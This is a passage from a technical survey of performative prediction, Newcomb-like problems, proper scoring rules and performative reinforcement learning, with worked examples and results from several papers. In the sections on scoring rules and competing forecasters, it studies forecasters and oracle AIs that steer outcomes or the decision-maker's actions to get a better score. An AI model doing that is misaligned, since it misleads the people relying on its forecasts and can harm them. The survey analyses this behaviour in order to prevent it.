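### A simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on credit data from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. They used the records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features for each person. The simulated applicants could change three of these features: how much of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. The lender predicted default using logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, which made the loss strongly convex.

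Each applicant wanted a low predicted risk but paid a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for moving from features x to x′. Setting the derivative of benefit minus cost to zero gives

x′ = x − εθ

for the three features that applicants could change. A larger ε makes changes cheaper and therefore bigger. If ε is 1 and the model puts a weight of 0.5 on open credit lines, every applicant lowers that feature by half a standard deviation. These changes affected only how applicants looked to the model, and the same people defaulted as before.

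Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. In a two-feature version, which Perdomo and colleagues could plot, retraining ended close to the performative optimum when ε was small and oscillated when it was large.

The theoretical limits on ε were stricter than necessary in the simulation. Among the values tested, only ε = 0.01 met the condition that guarantees convergence for retraining. None met the condition for single gradient steps, yet this procedure also converged when ε was small. The simulated applicants followed a formula that Perdomo and colleagues had already proved to be ε-sensitive, so the simulation is a check on the mathematics and gives little evidence about real borrowers.

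### How far a stable point can be from the optimum

Convergence would be enough for the bank if stable points were always nearly optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point θ_PS and every performative optimum θ_PO satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

Here L_z is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. One way to derive the bound is to consider moving a distance r from the stable point to the optimum. On the data from the stable point, this move raises the expected loss by at least (γ/2)r², because the loss is strongly convex and the stable point minimizes it. The move also shifts the data by at most εr, which can lower the expected loss by at most L_zεr. The optimum has no higher performative risk than the stable point, so the decrease must be at least as large as the increase, and r can be at most 2L_zε/γ.

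In Newcomb's problem, the loss −(10z + 1 − θ) is linear in θ, so its curvature γ is zero and the bound is infinite. Retraining still converges, and in one round, because two-boxing is the best reply whatever the box contains.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty. The effect on the running example, worked here for a perfect predictor, shows what the bound then guarantees. Adding (γ/2)θ² to the loss gives

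DPR(θ, θ′) = −10θ − 1 + θ′ + (γ/2)θ′²

PR(θ) = −9θ − 1 + (γ/2)θ².

For any fixed θ, the best reply is still θ′ = 0, so two-boxing remains the stable point. The optimum is min(1, 9/γ). A unit change in z changes the loss by 10, so L_z = 10. The probability of a full box moves one for one with θ, so ε = 1. The bound is therefore 20/γ.

| Penalty γ | Stable point | Optimum | Bound on the distance | Payoff at the optimum, before the penalty |
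|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 2.22 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 5.05 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

Because θ is a probability, two policies can differ by at most 1, so the bound rules nothing out until γ exceeds 20. By then the penalty has pushed the optimum below 0.45. The penalty narrows the gap by making one-boxing less attractive, and retraining leads to two-boxing at every value of γ.

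The example also meets the requirements for convergence by a wide margin. The contraction argument uses β only to bound how much the gradient changes with the data, and here the gradient is 1 + γθ whatever the box contains.

### Online learning and stable mixtures

The guarantees so far require data that respond weakly and smoothly to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026) call this a severe limitation. They cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where a student's chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help. They also cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is sufficiently above 1. The problem is then in the same class as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

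Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by letting the learner randomize over several models. A mixture μ of models is stable to within a tolerance τ if

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ min over θ′ of E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + τ,

where both expectations draw θ from μ and then z from D(θ). In words, no single model would have done much better on the data that the mixture brings about. People react to whichever model the learner draws, not to the mixture itself.

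Their result concerns online learning, in which a learner picks a model θₜ in each round and then finds out the loss function ℓₜ for that round. External regret is the gap between the learner's total loss and that of the best fixed model on the same sequence of loss functions:

Regret_T = Σ ℓₜ(θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓₜ(θ).

An algorithm has sublinear regret, or "no regret", if this gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its average regret per round goes to zero. Many standard algorithms achieve this, including gradient descent with shrinking steps on convex losses.

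Farina and Perdomo prove that if a deterministic algorithm has sublinear external regret and the loss is bounded, an equal mixture of the models it deployed is stable, with an expected tolerance of Regret_T/T. This is because regret compares the deployed models with the best alternative on the data those models produced, and the definition of a stable mixture makes the same comparison. Regret uses one sampled data point per round where the definition uses the whole distribution, but these sampling errors average to zero. The theorem needs no assumption about how the data distribution depends on the model, because no-regret algorithms work even against an opponent who chooses each loss after seeing the model.

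In the earlier example, the forecast alternated between 0 and 1 because the forecaster refit only to the latest outcome. If the forecaster instead refits to all past outcomes, starting from 0, the forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2, and the outcomes split evenly between 0 and 1. No fixed forecast does better than 1/2 on such data, so the mixture of these forecasts is nearly stable, although no single forecast is, and in this case it is also nearly optimal.

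However, a no-regret algorithm may need many deployments. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year, so Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, seek stability with as few deployments as possible. For a convex loss with d parameters and tolerance τ, their method needs about d·log(1/τ) deployments. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, that is roughly 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The standard guarantee for gradient descent would require about a million.

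Their algorithm deploys a model and measures the average gradient of the loss on the resulting data. Because the loss is convex, this gradient rules out about half of the remaining models as improvements on the deployed one. The algorithm deploys its next model from the other half and repeats until the remaining region is negligible. It then weights the deployed models so that no alternative beats the mixture by more than τ.

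Farina and Perdomo also prove that, for small tolerances, no method can do substantially better in the worst case. They show that convexity is essential by constructing a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4. When the older condition εβ/γ ≤ 1 holds, the average of their mixture's parameters is a stable model, so the deployer doesn't need to randomize.

### External regret and policy regret in Newcomb's problem

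These results cover Newcomb's problem, and what they imply for it can be worked out exactly. Let an agent play the running example for T rounds, one-boxing with probability θₜ in round t. If zₜ records whether the box is full, the agent's average payoff in that round is 10zₜ + 1 − θₜ. External regret leaves the contents as they were, so a fixed policy θ would have earned 10zₜ + 1 − θ. The best fixed policy in this comparison is always two-boxing, and the agent's regret is

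Regret_T = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_T.

The agent's average regret is therefore its average probability of one-boxing, so an algorithm has sublinear regret here if and only if the share of rounds in which it one-boxes tends to zero. The formula holds at every accuracy α, even for a predictor that learns from earlier rounds. Farina and Perdomo similarly extend their theorem to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. Gradient descent, for example, lowers θ step by step until it reaches 0, because the loss has a slope of 1 in θ in every round.

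Policy regret uses a different comparison. It asks what a fixed policy would have earned if the agent had followed it from the start and the environment had responded to that policy. With a fixed map, it is the sum of PR(θₜ) over the rounds minus T times the lowest performative risk. The two measures rank policies in opposite orders against a perfect predictor:

| Policy | Payoff per round | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
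|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| One-box half the time | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Always two-box | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The agent with no external regret has the lowest payoff in the table. Farina and Perdomo mention that earlier researchers found problems in which stable solutions have the highest possible performative risk. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is such a problem.

The agent can calculate external regret from past rounds alone, while policy regret, like performative optimality, also depends on how the environment would respond to policies the agent hasn't tried. Oesterheld and colleagues point to a setting studied by Jagadeesan and colleagues in 2022 in which no-regret policies do converge to performative optima. To predict how a "no-regret" algorithm will behave in a Newcomb-like environment, one therefore needs to know what its regret is measured against.

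### Why one might want a stable forecaster

Payoffs in Newcomb's problem measure what the agent wants, whereas a forecaster's score is meant to get accurate information for whoever asked for the forecast. Proper scoring rules achieve this when forecasts don't influence events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) showed that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating the outcome when forecasts can influence events. Chan also proposed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with two outcomes.

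To prove that every strictly proper rule can reward an inaccurate forecast, Oesterheld and colleagues start from a world in which every forecast fulfils itself. All forecasts are then honest, but the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the probabilities, so the expert prefers some more extreme forecast to a given moderate one. Now let the world dampen the forecast slightly, so that the true probability is

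f(p) = (1 − a)p + ap*.

Only p* is now self-fulfilling. If a is small, though, the extreme forecast remains almost accurate and keeps most of its advantage.

The effect can be large. In an example constructed for this report, p* is 0.6, a is 0.1, and the expert is scored by squared error. An honest forecast of 60% has an expected error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the event's probability by 36 percentage points, to 96%, so it is off by 4 points and has an expected error of 0.04, the lowest available.

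Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a smooth response function is drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability that an optimal forecast is also accurate is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. They also prove an upper limit on the optimal forecast's inaccuracy, and this limit shrinks as the forecast's influence weakens. But when the influence can be arbitrarily close to one for one, the optimal forecast and the self-fulfilling one can be almost as far apart as probabilities allow, even with only two outcomes.

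A better scoring rule helps only in part. For two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the inaccuracy as small as desired. However, they prove that under every rule with this guarantee, the stakes vary enormously from one probability to another, as if one paid a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small. Adding the quadratic penalty from the previous bound doesn't help either, because a penalized scoring rule rewards dishonest forecasts even when the forecasts have no influence.

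Stability avoids this incentive, because under a strictly proper scoring rule the stable forecasts are exactly the self-fulfilling ones. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and gradient descent can reach these forecasts under suitable conditions. In their setting, a learner has sublinear external regret if and only if its total prediction error is sublinear. Prediction markets also produce nearly self-fulfilling forecasts if each trader has little weight.

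An oracle AI, which only makes predictions, might be safer if trained this way, because it would have no incentive to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts to raise its score. In the bank-run example, an expert restricted to the three self-fulfilling forecasts and scored by a strictly proper rule would choose 10% or 90% over 60%, since the score of an honest forecast is highest at an extreme. A stable learner could end at any forecast its training can reach, depending on where it started, so this training does not guarantee that the bank survives.

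The learner two-boxes in Newcomb's problem because it treats the environment's response as a constant, and the forecaster is honest for the same reason. People disagree about whether this is a fault, and I think the answer depends on whether anyone wants the response steered. In Newcomb's problem the agent wants the box filled, but the newspaper's readers want to know how likely a bank run is and would not want the forecaster to cause one to get a better score.

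### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes a way to get honest forecasts without relying on how the forecaster was trained. The decision-maker asks for a forecast conditional on each action it might take. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the decision-maker's reaction, conditioning on the action removes that influence. But the forecaster can still affect which action the decision-maker takes.

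Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A good outcome has a 50% probability under one action and 25% under another. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the expert's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action has a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker takes the other one, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because that action's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can prevent this for a single expert when the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

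Joint scoring rules use at least two experts and make their rewards zero-sum by giving each expert its own score minus the average score of the others. An expert gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action, because that raises the other experts' scores just as much. It gains only by forecasting the results of the chosen action more accurately than its rivals. If the decision-maker also trusts the most favorable forecast for each action, then in every equilibrium it takes its preferred action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this.

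In the hospital example, a single expert would do best to forecast a 90% risk of death without extra care and an even higher risk with it. The hospital would then withhold the care, and the 90% forecast would be accurate. With two competing experts, either could gain by reporting the true 20% risk with extra care, and the hospital would then provide that care.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly initialized neural network determined the outcome probabilities. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their overall accuracy fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy rose for all actions and utility kept increasing. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

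The theorems assume that all experts know the true probabilities, although one experiment used forecasts that differed slightly and gave similar results. Under the basic rule, experts have no strict incentive to be honest about actions that the decision-maker rejects. Hudson's remedy is for the decision-maker to randomize among acceptable actions. The method also requires the forecast to affect the outcome through one decision-maker's choice among the listed actions. A newspaper that publishes the risk of a bank run has thousands of readers who decide separately, so it would have to ask for forecasts conditional on what all of them do.

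## Reinforcement learning when the environment depends on the policy

The banks and forecasters discussed so far fit their models to data about other people's behavior. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts over many steps and learns from the rewards it receives. The usual model of its environment is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues generalize this to a Newcomblike decision process, where the transition function T and the reward function R also take the agent's whole policy π as an argument:

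T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π).

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Both functions are defined even for actions that π never takes, so one can ask what two-boxing would earn under a policy that always one-boxes.

For an autonomous car, the action a might be braking at a junction, while the policy π is the driving style other drivers have come to expect. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers already bully timid autonomous cars, but they think most real environments are only partly Newcomb-like, because much of what a car meets on the road responds only to its actions. Their framework allows any reaction to the policy, whereas game theory usually assumes that the other players respond in their own best interest. Human drivers may not, since few people reason accurately about rare events such as crashes.

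A process is continuous if T and R change continuously with the policy's action probabilities, as they do, for example, when the environment estimates those probabilities by sampling the agent's actions. A continuous process always has an optimal policy, but standard methods can fail to find it because they rely on the Bellman optimality equation. Under that equation, a state is worth as much as the best action available in it. In the running example with a perfect predictor, the state is worth 10 to an agent that always one-boxes, but two-boxing would be worth 11 under that same policy.

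### Learning the values of actions

Bell and colleagues study value-based agents. For each state s and action a, such an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking a in s and then following its policy. After every step, the agent moves the estimate towards what it has just observed. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries something else. A softmax agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is a temperature that it gradually lowers. It chooses almost at random when τ is high and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate when τ is low.

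Suppose such an agent's policy converges, the agent takes only actions with the highest estimates in the limit, and these estimates become accurate for the limiting policy. Bell and colleagues prove that the limiting policy is then ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often. If the policy kept taking an inferior action, that action's estimate would eventually fall below a better action's, and the agent would stop taking it. The accuracy condition holds in continuous processes for Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA, three standard update rules, provided that the agent stores its estimates in a table, never stops exploring and uses suitable learning rates.

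In the running example, the policy can therefore converge only to two-boxing every time. The loss can be far larger in other problems. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent takes action 1 with probability x. Action 1 earns 1 − 100(x − 1/2)² and action 2 earns −100(x − 1/2)². The optimal policy has x = 0.505 and earns about 0.50. But for any x, action 1 earns 1 more than action 2, so the only ratifiable policy takes action 1 every time and earns −24 (calculated here).

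The conclusion is weaker for an agent that stops exploring. The actions its limiting policy takes must all be equally good, but an action it no longer takes might be better. Any deterministic policy meets this condition, so an agent that no longer tries two-boxing can settle on one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy. Each policy π has a corresponding set of policies that use only the best actions under π. These sets are convex and vary with π in a way that meets the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so some policy belongs to its own set and is therefore ratifiable. A discontinuous process may have no ratifiable policy.

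### When learning does not settle

An agent may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy agent always favors one city, so it can't converge to that policy. If it never stops exploring, it can't converge to any other policy either.

Softmax agents can mix actions in any proportion, but Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to make them fail too. It has three actions arranged in a circle, and its only ratifiable policy takes each a third of the time. Near that policy, the reward for an action is approximately the probability of the next action in the circle plus 5.1 times the action's own probability (a simplified formula). If the agent happens to take one action slightly more often, that action's reward rises, so the agent takes it more often still. Bell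 and colleagues prove that a softmax agent almost surely never converges in this problem if it explores forever, updates all actions at the same rate and lowers its temperature to zero.

They also simulated an asymmetric Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability x, going there earns 10 − 5x on average and staying in Damascus earns 10x. The two averages are equal at x = 2/3, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the optimal one, with an average reward of 6.67.

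The simulated softmax agents reliably reached the optimal mixture if they cooled slowly enough. Their temperature after n rounds was n^(−c), so a larger c meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent valued going to Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. (An agent stuck on always going there would value it at about 5.) They simulated 20,000 runs for each value of c that was a multiple of 0.025. To examine a kink in the success rate at c = 0.5, they also simulated 510,000 runs at each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55.

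A calculation for this report suggests why speed matters. Suppose a softmax agent chooses between two actions whose estimates differ by 1. After 100 rounds with c = 0.3, it still tries the action with the lower estimate about 1.8% of the time. With c = 0.5, it does so about once in 22,000 rounds, so it has almost no chance to correct that estimate if it is wrong.

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax agents never converge in this game, and that even the share of rounds in which an ε-greedy agent plays each move never converges. They have not proved either claim, and their evidence is an analysis of the direction in which the shares tend to move and five runs of each kind of agent. In these runs, the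 ε-greedy agents switched between moves at longer and longer intervals.

This game also shows that a ratifiable policy can be the worst one available. Wins and losses are equally likely, so an agent loses 4.5 on average in every round that isn't a draw. An agent that always plays rock always draws and earns 0, the best possible result. Mixing evenly is the only ratifiable policy and earns −3 on average, the lowest of any policy (both results are derived here). An agent that failed to converge but stayed with each move for a long time would do much better than one that converged.

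### Playing Newcomb's problem repeatedly

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified reinforcement learners, including SARSA, learned the action with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem, which excludes one-boxing only when the predictor reads the policy. If a reliable predictor instead foresees the agent's actual choice, one-boxing earns more on average, so an ordinary learner learns to one-box.

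An agent can one-box most of the time without converging, even against a predictor that reads its policy. In an example worked out for this report, an ε-greedy agent faces a perfect predictor. The agent explores in 1% of rounds and estimates each action's value by averaging all its past rewards from that action. If it starts with random play, its estimates are about 5 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing. It switches to two-boxing, finds the opaque box almost always empty, and soon values two-boxing below 5. It then switches to one-boxing, and its estimate for one-boxing climbs to nearly 10.

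From then on, the agent usually gets 11 when it experiments with two-boxing, because its policy is still to one-box. These experiments gradually raise its estimate for two-boxing until it prefers to two-box. The predictor then leaves the box empty, and the reward of about 1 lowers the estimate again. One of these rounds offsets about nine experiments, so the agent deliberately two-boxes only about once in 900 rounds. Its policy never converges, although it one-boxes in roughly 99% of rounds.

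The result depends on the agent's starting point and how it explores. An agent that starts with a very low estimate for one-boxing would keep two-boxing. A softmax agent whose temperature falls slowly changes its probabilities only gradually, so its two estimates reflect nearly the same policy. The estimate for two-boxing then stays about 1 higher, and the agent drifts towards two-boxing. In each case, the agent learns to one-box if one-boxing is associated with full boxes in its own records.

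Bell and colleagues have a related theorem about how often an agent takes each action when its policy doesn't converge. In problems with a single state, if each action's share of rounds approaches a limit and exploration fades away, all actions with a positive limiting share must earn the same reward when the agent plays them exclusively. In Newcomb's problem these rewards are 10 and 1, so the share of one action must approach 100%, but the theorem doesn't determine which one.

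A learner could avoid the difficulty by estimating the value of whole policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but consider its practicality an open question.

### Performative reinforcement learning

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend performative prediction to agents that act over many steps. Deploying a policy π turns the environment into a decision process M(π), with its own transition probabilities and rewards. Let V(π′; M(π)) be the value of following π′ in the process that π has produced. The two solution concepts carry over directly:

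- A performatively optimal policy maximizes V(π; M(π)).
- A performatively stable policy π maximizes V(π′; M(π)) over π′.

Their smallest example has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the agent takes *a* with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for *a* and 1/2 + εθ for *b*, where ε is a small positive number. Always taking *b* is stable and gives an average reward of 1/2 per step. Taking *a* with probability 1/4 raises the average to 1/2 + ε/8, because taking *a* more often increases the reward for *b*.

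Repeated retraining works much as it does for predictive models, but the analysis is harder, because a change in the transition probabilities also changes how often any policy visits each state. Mandal and colleagues therefore optimize the occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. They subtract a penalty of (λ/2)‖d‖² and prove that retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalized problem if

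λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy. With S = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε_r = ε_p = 0.01, λ would have to exceed 211,200 (calculated here). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their discounted total can't exceed 10, so a penalty of this size would far outweigh them.

Much smaller penalties were enough in the experiments. The learner steered an actor through a grid towards a goal, while other agents could give up some reward to override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when the other agents responded very abruptly to the learner's policy. With smoother responses, it settled if λ was large enough. The other agents followed a formula, so these tests are weak evidence of how people would respond.

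In practice, the agent can observe M(π) only by following π. Mandal and colleagues' guarantee for limited data therefore requires the deployed policy to have some chance of taking every action that the best policy for the new environment would take. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent that never two-boxes can't learn from its own data how much two-boxing would earn.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to linear Markov decision processes, a standard model of problems with very many states. According to Chen and Huang (2025), earlier work in this field aimed only at stable policies. Their paper, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a method for reaching the optimal one.

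### Stable policies and ratifiable policies

Mandal and colleagues say that Bell and colleagues' setting doesn't lead to a notion of equilibrium, because the environment's response is random. But if the environment draws its response afresh at every step, averaging over the randomness gives a single decision process M(π) for each policy. A ratifiable policy is then an equilibrium in much the same sense as a stable policy.

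The correspondence between ratifiability and performative stability, worked out here, depends on which states one checks. A policy that is ratifiable in every state takes only the best actions in each, given that it will continue to be followed. By a standard result about Markov decision processes, such a policy is optimal in the fixed process M(π), so it is performatively stable. A performatively stable policy takes only the best actions in the states it can reach, but it may choose badly in other states.

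A policy can be ratifiable in every state it visits without being stable. Suppose an agent in a hall can leave and receive 1, or enter a room with two doors, one worth 10 and the other worth 0. Its policy is to leave, and to pick the door worth 0 if it ever enters the room. Under that policy, entering is worth 0 and leaving is worth 1, so the policy is ratifiable in the hall, the only state it visits. It isn't stable, because another policy could enter the room and collect 10. Ratifiability and stability coincide in problems with a single state, such as Newcomb's problem.

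### Mixtures of policies

Most of the convergence results above assume that the environment changes smoothly with the policy. Opponents who always choose their best reply can violate this assumption, because a small change in the policy may make them switch to a completely different strategy. For predictive models, Farina and Perdomo removed the assumption by letting the learner randomize over models. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) finds that randomizing over policies only partly removes it for reinforcement learning.

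A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would have earned more, on average, in the decision processes that the mixture brings about. The test for local stability is weaker. It sums the gains from choosing differently in each state, weighting each state by how often the deployed policies visit it rather than how often the alternative would. For a single policy, local stability means that the policy is ratifiable in the states it visits, and global stability is ordinary performative stability.

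Mandal separates the two with a "survival chain". At each stage the agent picks action 1 or action 2. One action is safe at every stage, and the other may end the run with no reward. The environment sets the safe action to whichever one gives the deployed policy the lower chance of survival. The table, calculated for this report, uses two stages and a 50% chance of surviving an unsafe action.

| Policy | Survival if action 1 is safe | Survival if action 2 is safe | Average |
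|---|---|---|---|
| Either action with equal probability | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Action 1 first, then either with equal probability | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5625 |
| Action 1 at both stages | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

A mixture of nearly even policies faces each version of the environment half the time. Changing the choice at one stage gains nothing on average, so the mixture is almost locally stable. Changing it at both stages raises the average survival probability to 0.625. But if the agent deployed this alternative, the environment would make action 2 safe, and the agent would survive with a probability of only 0.25. No mixture is globally stable, because no deployed policy can survive with a probability above 0.5625, while always taking action 1 or always taking action 2 would average at least 0.625 in the environments that any mixture brings about.

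Mandal proves that a simple online algorithm always reaches local stability, however abruptly the environment responds. The algorithm repeatedly raises the probability of high-value actions, with larger increases in states that the policy visits often. For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of a fixed reference, although they may change abruptly within that range and the rewards may respond in any way. A similar algorithm then reduces the possible gain from switching policies to at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. This limit is zero if transitions don't depend on the policy, as in Newcomb's problem.

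The upper bound on the gap can be too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, it is 9, while rewards between 0 and 1 have a discounted total of at most 10. Mandal also proves that some gap is unavoidable, but the lower bound for the same values is only about 0.011. This lower bound applies to learners with limited data, for instance at most 8,333 runs in a problem with 20 actions. The survival chain gives an even smaller lower bound that holds for any amount of data.

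As with predictive models, these results assume that the environment responds to the policy drawn from the mixture. Suppose that in Death in Damascus the agent tosses a coin and then deploys either "always stay" or "always flee". If Death reads the deployed policy, he always waits in the city the agent chooses, and the agent earns 0. The agent earns 5 on average if Death can read only the mixture and has to guess, or if it deploys a single policy that tosses the coin after Death has read it. Mandal leaves aside environments that respond to the mixture itself, so these guarantees don't directly cover a predictor that knows how the agent draws its policy but not which policy it drew.

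### Environments that simulate the agent

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues let the environment simulate the agent on any history of observations, rewards and actions, so rewards can depend on what the agent would do in situations that haven't occurred. They argue that an agent needs to reason about its own hypothetical behavior to do well across many such environments.

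In the Tempting Button example, the agent sees a button in 25% of rounds. Its reward is 1 if it pushes the button and −1 if it doesn't. When there is no button, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were one, and the reward is −1 if the agent would push and 1 if it wouldn't. Always pushing averages −0.5 per round, and never pushing averages +0.5.

Alexander and colleagues tested four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds:

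| Algorithm | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

Ratifiability explains the first two scores. Whenever the agent sees a button, pushing it earns 2 more than not pushing, so the only ratifiable policy always pushes. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, so Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them, but they also did badly. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, because the agent pays on tails and collects its reward on heads, when it has nothing to decide. A predictor of single actions would not help the learner here as it does in Newcomb's problem, because no recorded round would contain both the payment and the reward.

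The environment can even simulate histories that are impossible for the agent because they contain an action it would never take. Alexander and colleagues describe two agents that take action a in every situation they can reach. The environment simulates what each would do after taking action b. It gives a reward of 1 to the agent that would then take a, and no reward to the one that would take b again.

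## Finding the performative optimum and playing as Stackelberg leader

Retraining and value-based learning treat the environment's response as fixed while they improve a policy, so the policies they converge to are stable or ratifiable. To find the performative optimum, an agent has to account for how the environment will respond to the policy it chooses. In game theory, this makes the agent a Stackelberg leader, a player who moves first and anticipates the other player's response.

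### The leader's problem

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then picks a best response, the reply that gives the follower the highest payoff. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a strategy that gives the leader the best result after the follower has replied.

Strategic classification is a Stackelberg game because the institution deploys its classifier before people change their features in response. Perdomo and colleagues include this response in the distribution map D(θ), which pairs each person's features after their best response to θ with their original outcome.

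Let μ be the population's behavior and L(μ, θ) the institution's expected loss. As leader, the institution chooses θ to minimize L(μ_BR(θ), θ), where μ_BR(θ) is the population's best response to θ. This loss equals the performative risk PR(θ), because D(θ) is the distribution of the data that the population produces when it behaves as μ_BR(θ). The leader's equilibrium is therefore the performative optimum.

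Perdomo and colleagues also bound how much an institution loses by retraining instead of leading. When their convergence conditions hold, the stable classifier's performative risk exceeds the leader's by at most 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, where L_θ limits how fast the loss changes with the model. This bound, like the earlier one on distance, is infinite in Newcomb's problem.

Response maps need not come from best responses. Bell and colleagues point out that people usually respond to a simplified picture of a self-driving car's policy, even when a more detailed one is available. Game theory makes the stronger assumption that players best-respond, and can therefore make predictions and recommendations for several players at once.

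The leader's best policy depends on the follower's payoffs, as Newcomb's problem shows (worked here). Suppose the predictor gets 1 for guessing the agent's action correctly and 0 otherwise. Its best response is to guess the likelier action, so it fills the box whenever the agent one-boxes more than half the time. The agent, as leader, should therefore one-box just over half the time. It then always finds a full box and takes the extra 1 in almost half the rounds, for an average of nearly 10.5. The perfect predictor of the running example, which fills the box with probability p, needs a different payoff, such as a squared-error score for a probability forecast. One can always invent a payoff that makes a known response optimal, but that payoff gives no independent reason to expect any particular response to an untried policy.

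### Who leads depends on who adapts faster

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past that filter, so the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers' results depend on the retrained filter. They do best to choose emails that will produce a favorable filter, so they lead. Other researchers observed ride-sharing drivers doing something similar. The drivers went offline together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then came back.

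Zrnic and colleagues prove that an institution can reach the equilibrium in which it leads or the one in which the population leads by choosing how fast it updates, provided that its speed differs enough from the population's. For slow updates, they assume that the institution's loss as leader is convex and that the population's average regret vanishes between updates. For fast updates, the institution must get close to its best response before the population moves again.

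Leading isn't always an advantage. In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading, and in one of Zrnic and colleagues' regression examples, both sides can prefer the population to lead. The table applies their formulas to a single feature that has a true weight of 1 and that people can inflate by up to 2 units.

| | Institution leads | Population leads |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of the feature | 2 | 1 |
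| Weight the model gives the feature | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Institution's loss, leaving out noise | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Average rise in predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |

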